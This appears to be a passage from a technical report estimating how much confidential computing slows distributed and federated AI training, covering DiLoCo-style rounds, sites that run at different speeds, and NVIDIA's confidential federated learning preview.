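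Covenant-72B instead moves data between GPU and CPU to save GPU memory. Each participant keeps the optimizer's data on the GPUs during training and swaps it for the unsent changes during an exchange. If each value takes four bytes, about 1,730 GB moves in each round. This would take about 22 seconds over eight encrypted paths, compared with 4 seconds with CC off. The added 18 seconds is 1.4 percent of a round. Sending one update and receiving 19 others would take about half a second on the same encrypted paths.

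Low-communication training might also reduce the overhead between servers in the same building. In the earlier example with 16 servers, each GPU spent an estimated 3.3 seconds per step sending gradients through CPU memory. If each server instead trained alone for 30 steps and then exchanged an update of the same size, the average would fall to 0.11 seconds per step. Each server would need to hold a complete model, as each participant in Covenant-72B did. Nobody appears to have tried this with CC on, and the developer would have to check that less frequent updates didn't harm the model.

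### Sites that run at different speeds

CC can slow a run indirectly when only some sites use it. In standard DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one before starting the next round. If one of eight equal sites turns on CC and its steps take 13 percent longer, the other seven wait 650 seconds in every 5,650-second round, and the whole run loses 11.5 percent of its throughput. If the sites didn't wait, the loss would be only 1.4 percent. With a slowdown of 1.48×, the highest measured for training on one server with NVIDIA's own drivers, the run would lose 32 percent with waiting and 4 percent without it.

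One remedy is to give each round a fixed duration and let each site complete as many steps as it can. The confidential site would then finish about 442 steps while the others finish 500. Its update should have slightly less weight in the average because it comes from less data.

The best evidence on training across sites that run at different speeds comes from a test without CC. The Decoupled DiLoCo team trained a small model on eight groups of chips from two TPU generations. The slowest groups were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10 percent of artificial variation. These gaps are similar to many of the measured slowdowns from CC.

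| When the synchronizer combines updates | Useful computing time | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight groups report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one group reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one group reports, plus a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting for every group wasted 16 percent of the computing time, while not waiting at all produced a clearly worse model. A short wait avoided both problems. The synchronizer also gave more weight to groups that had processed more data. The result should carry over to a site slowed by CC, since the method depends on when updates arrive, whatever the cause of the delay. However, it comes from one small model with 2 billion parameters.

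Other designs tolerate larger differences in speed. In tests on models with about 1 billion weights, Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when participants' speeds differed by a factor of ten. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces the exact average with an approximate one, which is less affected when some workers are late.

Mixing confidential and ordinary sites also weakens the protection. Every DiLoCo site holds all the weights, so the operator of any site without CC can copy the model. Mixing sites makes sense if the developer owns the unprotected ones and rents the confidential ones. If the developer distrusts all the operators, every site needs CC, and the slowdowns will be more even across sites. Agora's participants each hold only part of the model, so one unprotected machine exposes less.

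### Confidential federated learning

Federated learning is the most likely setting for confidential training across sites. Several organizations, such as hospitals, train a shared model by each training on its own records and sending an update, rather than the data, to a server that combines the updates. The traffic resembles DiLoCo's, but the participants have more reason to distrust one another. A participant could steal the model, and someone who sees one participant's update might reconstruct some of that participant's data.

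NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a system that addresses both risks. The server combines updates inside a confidential VM, so its operator can't inspect them. Each participant also trains inside a confidential VM, which hides the model from the participant and runs only training code that the group has approved. The VM disables logins and restricts network connections.

The system is a technical preview. Organizations can run it on their own machines with AMD's SEV-SNP and H100 or Blackwell GPUs, or on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Support for Intel TDX on their own machines is still to come. NVIDIA warns that attestation won't detect code altered before the VM starts unless the VM's designers extend attestation to the whole software stack, including the training program.

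NVIDIA's description gives no training times with confidential computing on or off, and nobody appears to have published any for confidential training across sites, federated or otherwise. A useful test would time local training, copies between GPU and CPU, network transfer and waiting separately, because a slow link and slow encryption would look the same in a single total for the round.
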